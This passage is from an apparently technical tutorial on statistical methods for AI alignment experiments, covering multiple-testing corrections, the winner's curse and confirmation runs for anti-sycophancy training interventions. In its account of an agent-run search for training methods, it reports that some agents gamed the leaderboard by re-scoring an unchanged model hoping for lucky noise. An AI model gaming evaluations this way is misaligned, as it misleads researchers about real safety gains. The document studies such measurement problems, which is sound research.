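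Holm's 1979 procedure gives the same guarantee with more lenient thresholds. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/15, the second with 0.05/14, the third with 0.05/13, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and declares only the earlier ones significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level q. The team orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with i × q/15. It finds the last p-value that is within its threshold, and declares that result and all those before it significant. For example, with only two tests and q = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.040 and 0.045, both results are significant because the second p-value is within its threshold, even though the first is above its own. Holm's procedure would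 declare neither result significant.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their method with a trial that compared two treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The doctors who ran it tested for differences in 15 clinical events without correcting for multiple tests. The table shows the nine p-values below 0.05. The other six were 0.32 or higher.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
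|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0033 | 0.0063 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0033 | 0.0071 | 0.0300 |

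Three results are significant with Bonferroni or Holm, and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. The first three concern allergic reactions and bleeding. The fourth is the reduction in in-hospital deaths, which the doctors had presented as a main finding.

### Screening or shipping

For screening, the false discovery rate is usually the better choice. If one of five shortlisted interventions turns out to be useless, the team has wasted a few confirmatory runs, but missing a good intervention could be much worse. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) adds that q can be higher in screening than the usual thresholds for a single test. A q of 10 or 20 per cent seems reasonable if the team will retest everything on the shortlist.

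The family-wise error rate suits a decision to ship one intervention based on the current study alone. Even if the average share of false discoveries is low, the intervention the developer ships could be one of them. A team that screens first and then tests three finalists in fresh runs only has to correct for three tests in the second stage, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.017.

### What correction costs in the example study

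The stricter threshold makes real effects harder to find. To count as significant, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero with a threshold of 0.05, and at least 2.94 with a threshold of 0.0033. The detectable effects below are those the team would find 80 per cent of the time, a lower standard than the 90 per cent used earlier to plan the number of runs.

| Design, 96 runs | Detectable effect, no correction | Detectable effect, Bonferroni | Chance of finding a 4-point effect, no correction | Chance of finding a 4-point effect, Bonferroni |
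|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate arms of 6 runs | 6.5 points | 8.7 points | 41% | 11% |
| Switches, 48 runs on each side | 2.3 points | 3.1 points | over 99% | 98% |

In either design, the team would need about 82 per cent more runs to make up for the correction. But a team using switches can correct for 15 tests and still detect effects less than half as large as those it could detect with separate arms and no correction.

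Adding interventions so that there are 150 tests instead of 15 makes the Bonferroni threshold ten times stricter, but it raises the smallest detectable effect by only another 17 per cent if the standard error stays the same.

### Tests that share a control arm

With separate arms of equal size, the shared control gives any two of the 15 comparisons a correlation of 0.5. Without correction, the chance of at least one false positive is then about 36 per cent, compared with 54 per cent if the tests were independent. The average number of false positives is 0.75 in both cases, so when there are any with a shared control, there are about two on average instead of 1.4. A team that finds several modest successes should therefore check whether its control arm did unusually badly by chance.

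Bonferroni and Holm remain valid with any correlation, but they are stricter than necessary. *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* (Dunnett, 1955) introduced a test designed for this case. It divides each difference by its standard error, as an ordinary t-test does, but takes its threshold from the distribution of the largest t-statistic. At least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest t-statistic among the useless interventions exceeds the threshold. If the team picks a threshold that the largest of all 15 t-statistics would exceed only 5 per cent of the time when no intervention works, the family-wise error rate is at most 5 per cent.

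For 15 arms of six runs each and a control arm of the same size, the threshold falls from 2.94 standard errors with Bonferroni to 2.83, and the smallest detectable effect falls from 8.7 to 8.5 points. This small gain requires no extra runs.

The threshold still depends on how many arms the study has. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* describes chemistry students who added another compound to an analysis and found that an earlier result was no longer significant. In the library's simulation, a t-statistic of 2.1 has an adjusted p-value of 0.02 with one comparison, 0.08 with five and 0.12 with ten. An adjusted p-value already accounts for the number of comparisons, so the team can compare it directly with 0.05.

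Dunnett's test assumes normally distributed scores. A team can avoid this by resampling its own runs to find the distribution of the largest t-statistic. The procedure named after Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf works roughly like this:

1. Calculate the t-statistic for each intervention.
2. Subtract each arm's mean from its runs, so that only noise remains. Redraw the runs many times from this noise, calculate all the t-statistics each time, and record the largest, ignoring signs.
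3. Take the intervention with the largest observed t-statistic. Its adjusted p-value is the share of resamples in which the recorded value is at least as large.
4. If the adjusted p-value is below 0.05, set that intervention aside and repeat the comparison using only the interventions that remain. Stop at the first that fails.

Stepwise methods such as Holm's procedure set aside the interventions that have already passed and apply a more lenient threshold to the rest. In the library's invented data on ten compounds, a stepwise version of Dunnett's test lowered one adjusted p-value from 0.070 to 0.049. Resampling is less reliable with very few runs, because it's hard to estimate how often extreme scores occur from only a handful of scores.

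Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate when the tests have a certain kind of positive dependence. One-sided comparisons with a shared control meet this condition, but they leave open how widely the guarantee extends to two-sided tests. They also give a version that is valid under any dependence. For the team's 15 tests, this version divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15, or about 3.3.

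That division makes real effects harder to detect. In the heart attack trial, only three results would remain significant, and the threshold for the smallest p-value would be 0.001, stricter than Bonferroni's. The thresholds are more lenient than Bonferroni's only from the fourth-smallest p-value on, so a team that expects two or three of its interventions to work gains nothing from this version. It would do better to use Holm, which also controls the false discovery rate under any dependence.

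### How few runs limit a permutation test

A permutation test, which relabels the runs, needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. But with n runs on each side, it can't give a two-sided p-value below

2 / C(2n, n)

Here C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose which n of the 2n runs get the label "intervention". Even if every intervention run scores better than every control run, two of these labellings give an equally large difference, because swapping the intervention and control labels only reverses its direction.

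| Runs | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 against 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |
| 7 against 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |

With five runs against five, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008, so no result can pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 for 15 tests, however large the effect. Holm has the same limit, because the smallest p-value has to pass that threshold first. With Benjamini–Hochberg, results can pass only if at least three of the 15 do so together, because the first two thresholds, 0.0033 and 0.0067, are below 0.008. *Shallow Beliefs* reported this smallest possible p-value, which would have passed a Bonferroni correction for at most six tests.

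With six runs against six, the second-smallest possible p-value is 0.0043, which is too large to pass, so an intervention passes only if its six runs all score better than all six control runs. The team would detect an effect of 8.7 points 80 per cent of the time using normal-theory tests with a Bonferroni correction, but an effect of that size would meet this stricter condition only about 36 per cent of the time.

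An enlarged control arm solves the problem. With five intervention runs and 21 control runs, there are 65,780 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.000015. The factorial design has no practical limit on how small a p-value can be either. A team that can only use small arms can run a t-test with a noise estimate pooled from all 16 arms, if it is willing to assume that scores are roughly normal.

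Small studies can also use a somewhat less strict correction. If a test's smallest possible p-value is above a given threshold, the test can't produce a false positive at that threshold, but the usual corrections count it as if it could. *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016) improves on the standard thresholds for tests with only a limited set of possible p-values, and controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests.

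### Comparing several finished models

Two works from 2026 apply these corrections to comparisons between language models. Both use tests of capability, not safety.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The method treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, the model's effect, the question's difficulty and a remainder. It first tests whether the models differ at all, then compares them in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons.

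The accuracies ranged from 23.8 to 29.1 per cent. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly without correction, and three did with the Bonferroni or Holm correction. For one of those three, a slightly different but equally defensible analysis gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

Accounting for question difficulty made the overall test much more sensitive. The p-value was 0.0005, compared with 0.013 when the analysis ignored which question each answer belonged to. But a significant overall test shows only that some models differ, so the pairwise comparisons still need their own correction for multiple testing.

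Mandujano Reyes also simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared to differ in 19.2 per cent of simulations without correction and in 4.2 per cent with a Bonferroni correction. Six independent tests would have given an uncorrected rate of 26 per cent. The simulated rate was lower because some pairs have a model in common, much as comparisons with a shared control have the control in common.

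*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that runs such comparisons automatically, and demonstrates it by reanalysing the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, an older test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. By a simple normal approximation, all three would have been significant without the correction, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03. Chandrahas had only overall accuracies, so could not match the models' answers question by question. Matching would probably have made the tests more sensitive.

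A resampled p-value also cannot be lower than 1/(number of resamples + 1). With 200 resamples, this minimum is 0.005, so no result could pass a threshold of 0.0033. In the *evalci* demonstration, the five significant gaps all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036. With about 10,000 resamples and 36 tests, any gap too large for a resample to match would get this value, so readers can learn little from it about how strong the evidence is.

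Both works use the question as the unit of analysis. This is right for comparing existing models, because nobody will retrain them, but it would be wrong for the sycophancy study, where the unit is the training run. To use Mandujano Reyes's method there, the team would have to add a term for the chance variation between runs and test the interventions against it.

### Choosing the family when there are many behaviours

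The number of tests is clear if the team measures only sycophancy. If it also measures nine other behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or inventing facts, there are 150 tests, and the team has to decide which ones to correct together. Statisticians call a set of tests that are corrected together a family.

The choice of correction can change a study's conclusions. Benjamini and Yekutieli give the example of a 1979 study of children exposed to low levels of lead. It compared 35 outcomes, grouped into teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and tests of language and reaction time. Six outcomes showed a significant harm with a family-wise correction within each group, but only two did with a single family-wise correction for all 35, and critics attacked the study on this point. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gave nine significant outcomes whether it was applied within each group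 or to all 35.

A sensible rule is to include in the family every test that could have led to the same claim. If the team would announce any intervention that reduces sycophancy, the family is the 15 sycophancy tests. If it would announce an improvement on any behaviour, the family is all 150 tests. Chandrahas follows this rule by correcting for all 36 pairs, although the report highlights only eight.

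The team also has to fix the family before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose a grouping that makes its favourite intervention's effect significant. This applies to Benjamini–Hochberg too. Suppose the team is testing five doubtful interventions and only one succeeds. In a family of those five alone, that one would need a p-value of 0.01 or less. If the team adds ten interventions already known to work, it can pass with a p-value of up to 11 × 0.05/15, or 0.037.

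When behaviours are correlated, resampling can make the correction less strict. The team resamples whole runs, keeping each run's ten scores together. Two behaviours that nearly always rise and fall together then count as little more than one test, whereas Bonferroni counts them as two.

### Side effects

Interventions often affect behaviours they were not aimed at. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SteeringSafety* for steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it answers instead of retraining it. They steered three models with five methods, to remove refusals or to reduce hallucination or bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets. Social behaviours, which include sycophancy, worsened by up to 76 per cent. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political answers 25 per cent to the right and another's 28 per cent to the left.

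They summarise the side effects of each method as the square root of the average squared change on the behaviours it did not target. This measure can mislead someone looking for harm, because it counts improvements and harms equally and because squaring turns chance differences into apparent side effects. The tests of social behaviours had only about 110 prompts each, so small changes could easily be noise, although a change of 76 per cent is too large to be noise.

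For side effects, missing a harm may be worse than raising a false alarm, because a missed harm can reach users while a false alarm leads to another check. Suppose an intervention raises the rate of some other bad behaviour by two points, and this rate is as noisy as the sycophancy rate. In the factorial design, the team would find the harm 69 per cent of the time without correction, but only 13 per cent of the time with a Bonferroni correction for 150 tests, so it would be a mistake to apply the correction and then describe the intervention as free of side effects. Without correction, the 135 tests for side effects would produce about seven false alarms, which is few enough to recheck.

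A safer method is to require evidence that any harm is tolerable, as in the earlier rule that the whole confidence interval for a loss must lie below a tolerable limit. If an intervention has to pass this test on all nine other behaviours, the team doesn't need to correct for running nine tests. An intervention that does too much damage to one behaviour would have to pass the test on that behaviour to be accepted, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time with one-sided tests at 0.05. This 5 per cent maximum applies to each intervention separately, so a team that might ship several should still correct for the number of interventions.

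This rule needs precise estimates. If errors are independent, a harmless intervention in the example study would pass all nine tests only about 12 per cent of the time with a tolerable loss of two points, and about 82 per cent of the time with a tolerable loss of three. A team that wants the two-point limit has to plan for more runs.

Correcting for multiple tests can't reveal an effect on a behaviour that the team didn't measure. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested steering that makes models refuse fewer harmless requests. The steering worked, with some loss of safety on ordinary harmful requests. It also made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which a study without jailbreak tests would have missed.

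### The case against adjusting

Some researchers think these corrections do more harm than good. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that no adjustment is needed, because corrections reduce false positives only by making researchers more likely to miss real effects. Corrections also treat chance as the first explanation for whatever the data show, which Rothman considered a poor assumption for studying nature. The chemistry students' puzzle seems to support him, because the evidence about one compound didn't change when the students tested another.

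Estimating many effects doesn't change any single estimate, but it does change how the team uses it. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that researchers tend to emphasize their significant results. If a team reports all 15 estimates equally and acts on none, it has little reason to correct them for multiple testing. If it announces only the successes, readers need to know how often that practice would produce a success by chance.

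How much this matters depends on the list of interventions. If five of 100 speculative ideas work, uncorrected tests will add almost five false positives, so about half of the announced successes may be false even if the team finds all five real ones. Rothman's argument is much stronger for a short list of proven methods, such as the five in Sengupta's study, because few or none of them are useless and so there are few chances for false positives.

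Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima proposed a different solution in 2012. They fit one model to all the effects, assume that the true effects are draws from a common distribution, and estimate that distribution's spread from the data. Each estimate then moves towards the overall average, and noisier estimates move further. This method, called partial pooling, makes extreme claims rarer because it changes the estimates themselves, not just the significance threshold.

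Suppose the true effects in the example vary around zero with a standard deviation of two points. The table shows how large a measured reduction must be for the team to call it different from zero. With partial pooling, they do so when the 95 per cent interval around the pooled estimate excludes zero. The calculation ignores the correlation between estimates that comes from the shared control.

| Method | Separate arms | Switches |
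|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Partial pooling | 6.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Bonferroni | 6.8 points | 2.4 points |

With separate arms, the noise is larger than the typical effect, and partial pooling is as strict as Bonferroni. With switches, the estimates are precise enough that partial pooling changes them little, and the team avoids most of the loss of statistical power that comes with correcting for multiple tests.

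The results of partial pooling depend on the assumed distribution of true effects, though. Fifteen noisy estimates give only a rough idea of how much the true effects vary. If 14 interventions do nothing and one has a large effect, a normal distribution fits badly, and partial pooling will shrink the estimate of the one real effect too much. Partial pooling also doesn't guarantee a limit on the chance of a false claim, and a developer may want that guarantee before a release.

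A team can use different approaches for different purposes. It can publish all 15 estimates with ordinary confidence intervals, use partial pooling or the false discovery rate to decide what to test next, and use a family-wise correction only for the claim it bases a release on. Publishing the full list also lets readers who care about a different family of tests apply their own correction.

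## Picking the best intervention and correcting its estimated effect

Suppose none of the 15 interventions works and the team gives each one its own arm of six runs. Each arm's estimate is unbiased, because it would average zero over many repetitions of the study, but the best of the 15 estimates would show an average cut in sycophancy of about 2.8 points. This is because each arm's mean has a standard error of 4/√6, or 1.63 points, and the largest of 15 independent normal draws averages 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. Noise in the control arm makes the 2.8-point figure less certain but adds no further bias, because the team didn't choose the control for its score.

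The same thing happens, to some degree, whenever a team reports the top score. Count reductions as positive numbers, and write θ_j for the true effect of intervention j, θ̂_j for its unbiased estimate and w for the winner. Then

E[θ̂_w] = E[max θ̂_j] ≥ max θ_j ≥ E[θ_w]

The intervention with the highest estimate, the winner, has a true effect that is smaller on average than its estimate. The estimate for the truly best intervention averages max θ_j, and the highest estimate is always at least as large as that estimate. The winner's true effect can't exceed max θ_j, and it is smaller whenever noise gives a worse intervention the highest estimate. Suppose one of the 15 interventions removes four points and the others do nothing. The effective one wins about three times in four. The highest estimate averages about 4.3 points, while the winner's true effect averages about 3.0.

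With switches, the standard error falls to 0.82 points. The best of 15 useless interventions then appears to remove 1.4 points on average, and an intervention that really removes four points almost always has the largest estimated effect, with hardly any bias. Adding candidates makes the problem worse, but slowly. The largest of 150 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.74 for 15 draws.

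### A search through about 150 methods per failure

Chen and colleagues used AI agents to run a search of this kind for each of ten alignment failures. Four agents first compiled a survey of published methods. Five others, all based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, stopping early if the scores levelled off. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, wrote a description of it before seeing any results, and applied it to an open model with two to seven billion parameters. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or imitated a stronger model.

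A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks for the failure in question. The agents knew which benchmarks were used but never saw the test questions. The score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero.

| Failure | Methods proposed | Best score (% of gap closed) | Size of the larger test model |
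|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26 | 2× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39 | 2× |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40 | 2.7× |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41 | 4.7× |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57 | 3.7× |
| Social bias | 170 | 60 | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67 | 1.8× |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79 | 2× |
| Deception | 163 | 82 | 4.5× |
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96 | 2× |

Each method also had to pass a capability check made up of 300 questions on academic knowledge, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with explicit instructions to follow. A method failed only if its 95 per cent interval on any of these tests was entirely below the original model's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this catches only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten of the methods they report, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. None of these drops was large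 enough to fail the check, but a drop with every method is unlikely to be due to chance.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each method and could not revise it after seeing its score. Chen and colleagues trained models with each method, using three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, for example by 67 to 10 on jailbreaks and by 26 to 12 on sycophancy. On three failures, no human method both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents overtook the best human method after 6.4 hours on average.

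Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not iterate, and they say the agents' figure is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". They don't estimate the bias, but we can approximate it. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. If a model starts at 50 per cent on four such benchmarks and a method improves them all equally, the choice of examples alone gives the combined score a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best of 150 equally good methods would then look about nine points better than it is. The actual bias could be smaller, because the methods differed in quality and were all scored on the same tests, or larger, because training seeds add noise. The lead of 57 points on jailbreaks is far too large to be luck, but the lead of 14 points on sycophancy is less certain.

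The geometric mean makes the sycophancy score especially noisy. The winning method closed 68 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 per cent on another, which implies about 8 per cent on the third. A chance shift of four points in that third figure would lower the combined score to 21 or raise it to 30.

Some agents exploited noise by evaluating an unchanged model again in the hope of a better score. The researchers classified 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of these were such repeats. One lucky repeat reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the other 13 cheating methods did.

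### Results from outside the search

For each of the ten failures, the researchers held out another benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on that failure's held-out benchmark. Nobody had chosen these methods for their held-out scores, so this is good evidence that the improvements were real, though it doesn't confirm their size.

The researchers then picked the method with the best held-out score from the leaders on each leaderboard. They audited it with Petri in conversations of one, three and five turns, and it did better than the untrained model for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. They also applied it to a larger model, where it still improved the held-out score. Petri is the more independent test, because the larger models were scored on the same held-out benchmark used to choose the method. In four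 of the ten cases, the larger model also came from a different family, which makes the transfer more impressive.

Testing on one held-out benchmark is not always enough to show that a method generalises. Chen and colleagues report a separate test in which a team of agents optimised its method on a single prompt injection benchmark. The method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4 per cent on the usual held-out benchmark, so it would have looked like a general solution. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on the other.

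The audits also suggest that moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top made models little safer. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations: there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may be unable to learn more in 30 minutes, or the returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale. The winner's curse could also contribute, because luck that raises a method's leaderboard score doesn't carry over to its audit.

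Picking the best-scoring intervention favours those that passed the checks by luck, as well as those that scored well by luck. In a larger search, 12 agents spent a week training a 72-billion-parameter model against ten safety measures at once, and the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original. The winner passed this check by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10, and every version that outscored it had failed the check. When a search favours versions close to a limit and the measurements are noisy, the winner may well be over the limit, so a team should measure both the checks and the main outcome again on fresh data.

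Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Petri both guided the search and supplied the final score, so the 65 per cent is biased upwards in the same way as the leaderboard scores.

### Why the search can't rank the components

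The held-out results are much weaker evidence about which parts of a method work than about the whole method, because the agents chose each new method in light of earlier scores. Suppose methods close 10 per cent of the gap on average in the first half of a search and 30 per cent in the second. A useless component happens to be in an early leader, and the other agents copy it, so it appears in 10 per cent of the earlier methods and 90 per cent of the later ones. Methods with the component then close 28 per cent of the gap on average and methods without it 12 per cent, because the stage of the search confounds the comparison.

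The data contain a sign of this. More complex methods scored higher, but Chen and colleagues found that the correlation weakened or reversed when they compared methods from the same stage. Other components varied too little for much comparison. For example, 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

The researchers therefore repeated the whole sycophancy search with restrictions. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning, with any data they could construct, the best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. Also allowing a penalty for departing from the output probabilities of a frozen copy of the model raised this to 18.7 per cent. With no restrictions, it was 26.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the data, and describe this as a case study.

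That conclusion is plausible, but each figure is the maximum of a single search. In a similar comparison, the researchers removed tools such as internet access or the shared leaderboard, and the best scores ranged from 17.1 to 29.4 per cent. They say that results varied more between repeated searches under the same conditions than between conditions. Agents without internet access scored highest, which is more likely to be luck than a benefit of being offline.

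A factorial experiment on the winning method would directly test which of its components contribute to the effect. The best deception method, for instance, mixed six kinds of training example and changed only the model's attention layers. A team could switch five such features on and off in 16 planned combinations, as in Sengupta's study, and repeat each combination with several seeds.

### Fresh runs and held-out outcomes

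The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to train the winner again with new seeds and estimate its effect from the new runs alone. The noise in those runs had no influence on the choice, so the estimate is unbiased. It is tempting to add the old runs for extra precision, but this brings back part of the bias. With n₁ old runs and n₂ new ones,

bias of the pooled mean = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂) × bias of the original mean

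Suppose 15 arms all have no effect, and the one that looks best after six runs gets 18 new runs. Pooling all 24 runs still gives an estimated reduction of 0.7 points on average.

Testing the existing models on new prompts takes less compute than training new ones, but it removes less of the bias. In the example, the seeds account for almost three quarters of the variance between runs, so almost three quarters of the 2.8 points would remain. A favourable seed produces a model that really is less sycophantic, so the model will also tend to score well on new prompts. This part of the score is an error for a developer who wants to use the intervention on the next model, but not for one who wants to ship that same model. Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models do deal with seed luck, because each larger model needs a new training run.

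### Shrinking towards the group mean

If there is no budget for new runs, the team can correct the estimates it has. Partial pooling moves each one towards the average m of all the estimates:

corrected estimate = m + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (θ̂_j − m)

Here, s is the standard error of one estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The team can estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of the 15 estimates, using zero if the result is negative. With a shared control arm, s should include only the noise in the intervention's own arm, because noise in the control arm shifts all the estimates equally.

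Suppose the winner appears to remove five points, the average intervention removes one, and τ is two points. With separate arms, the fraction is 4 / (4 + 2.67), or 0.6, and the corrected effect is 3.4 points. With switches, the fraction is 0.86 and the corrected effect is 4.4 points. If none of the interventions works, the variance of the estimates will be close to s², so the estimate of τ² will be close to zero and the winner's corrected effect will be close to the average.

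If the true effects follow a normal distribution with this mean and spread, the corrected estimate needs no further adjustment for selection, because it is right on average across interventions with that score, whether or not they ranked first.

### Inference on winners

The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, take a different approach that needs no assumption about how the true effects are distributed. It starts from the fact that the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's, or it wouldn't be the winner. In the simplest case, with independent and normally distributed estimates, the winner's estimate therefore follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's estimate L cut off. If the true effect is θ, the probability that the winner scores at least x is

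P(θ) = [1 − Φ((x − θ) / s)] / [1 − Φ((L − θ) / s)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The corrected estimate is the θ for which P(θ) is one half, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The 95 per cent interval contains every θ for which P(θ) is between 0.025 and 0.975.

The table applies this to the design with switches, where s is 0.82 points and the winner appears to remove three points.

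| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| Corrected, runner-up at 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 to 4.6 |
| Corrected, runner-up at 2.5 | 2.4 | −2.0 to 4.5 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction. When the runner-up is close, the corrected estimate is lower and the conditional interval is too wide to be useful. The team could instead use an interval wide enough to cover all 15 true effects at once with 95 per cent probability. Here that interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4, whatever the runner-up scored. Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid that keeps the conditional interval within a very wide interval of this kind.

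### Corrections for leaderboards and prompt searches

Two works from 2026 adapt such corrections to language models. Both deal mainly with capability benchmarks.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a leaderboard overstates the top model's score. The method draws a random sample of the benchmark's tasks with replacement, ranks the models on that sample, and records how much higher the top-ranked model scores on the sample than on the full benchmark. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the differences. Each sample contains m tasks, fewer than the benchmark's N, because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws N tasks, is unreliable when models are nearly tied. Smaller samples are noisier, so the method multiplies the average difference by √(m/N) to estimate the bias on the full benchmark.

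On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task software engineering test with 173 entries, the two tied leaders scored 79.2 per cent. The estimated bias in their score was 0.9 points, and 11 other entries were too close to the leaders to distinguish from them. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

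To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. They warn that the method can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise. The method also accounts only for noise from the choice of tasks. A team comparing training interventions would have to resample runs instead, and six runs per arm are too few because the method is justified only for large samples.

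*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies searches for a better prompt. After the search, its method fixes the shortlist of prompts and randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half. It uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the weighted combination, then averages the result over ten such splits. On mathematics and law questions with 11 open models, the best prompt's score on the full pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value.

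However, much of that gap comes from the choice of reference. Each prompt's weight is proportional to the exponential of its accuracy, measured from 0 to 1, so two prompts with accuracies ten points apart get weights of 52.5 and 47.5 per cent. The reference is therefore close to the average quality of the shortlist, which the best prompt should exceed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can include differences between reporting rules. They also tested a version that picks the best prompt on one half of the questions and scores it on the other. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same questions were used for both steps, and this difference is probably a better guide to the winner's curse here. This version is the better choice for a team that will ship one intervention, although its confidence intervals are less reliable when candidates are nearly tied.

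### Giving more runs to the promising candidates

A team that can train in batches doesn't have to divide its runs equally. In successive halving, it gives every candidate a few runs, drops the worse half, and repeats with more runs for each survivor. The 96 runs could pay for three rounds of 32:

1. The 15 interventions and the control get two runs each.
2. The best seven interventions and the control get four more each.
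3. The best three interventions and the control get eight more each.

Each finalist ends up with 14 runs instead of six. The standard error of a comparison between two groups is 1.5 points with 14 runs in each, compared with 2.3 points with six. However, the first round can eliminate the best intervention. If one intervention removes four points and the others do nothing, this happens about 10 per cent of the time.

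Successive halving is one method for best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best option with as few trials as possible. The number of runs required is roughly proportional to the sum of σ²/Δ_j², where Δ_j is the gap between option j and the best one. If σ is four points, an option four points behind the best adds 1 to the sum, and an option one point behind adds 16. Most of the runs are therefore spent distinguishing the best option from others that are nearly as good, and a developer who would be happy with any of these can stop sooner.

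Adaptive allocation biases ordinary averages. Suppose an intervention with no effect gets two runs, and then four more only if the first two show less sycophancy than the true baseline. When they do, their average reduction is 2.3 points, which the four later runs dilute to 0.75. When they don't, the team drops the intervention, and its average stays at an increase of 2.3 points. Over all repetitions, the intervention appears to raise sycophancy by 0.75 points. Xinkun Nie and colleagues proved in 2018 that many common adaptive methods bias averages in this direction, making interventions look worse than they are. But the interventions that get the extra runs still look too good, and those are the ones the team will report.

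The final round gives unbiased estimates for the surviving interventions if the team ignores earlier runs, but picking a winner from that round biases the winner's estimate again. To estimate every intervention's effect without bias, the team can assign runs at random in each round, favoring promising candidates, and weight each run by the inverse of its probability of being assigned. This requires every candidate to have some chance of a run in every round, so it doesn't work with successive halving, which drops candidates.

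### Confirming the finalists

The most convincing remedy is a small second experiment in which the team has nothing left to choose. Before it begins, the team should write down which interventions are finalists, the exact recipe for each, the outcome and how it will be scored, the number of runs, and the result that would count as success. It then tests the finalists in three ways:

1. On fresh seeds, with new control runs as well, and with estimates based only on these runs.
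2. On a benchmark that played no part in the search, and preferably on more than one, given what happened with prompt injection.
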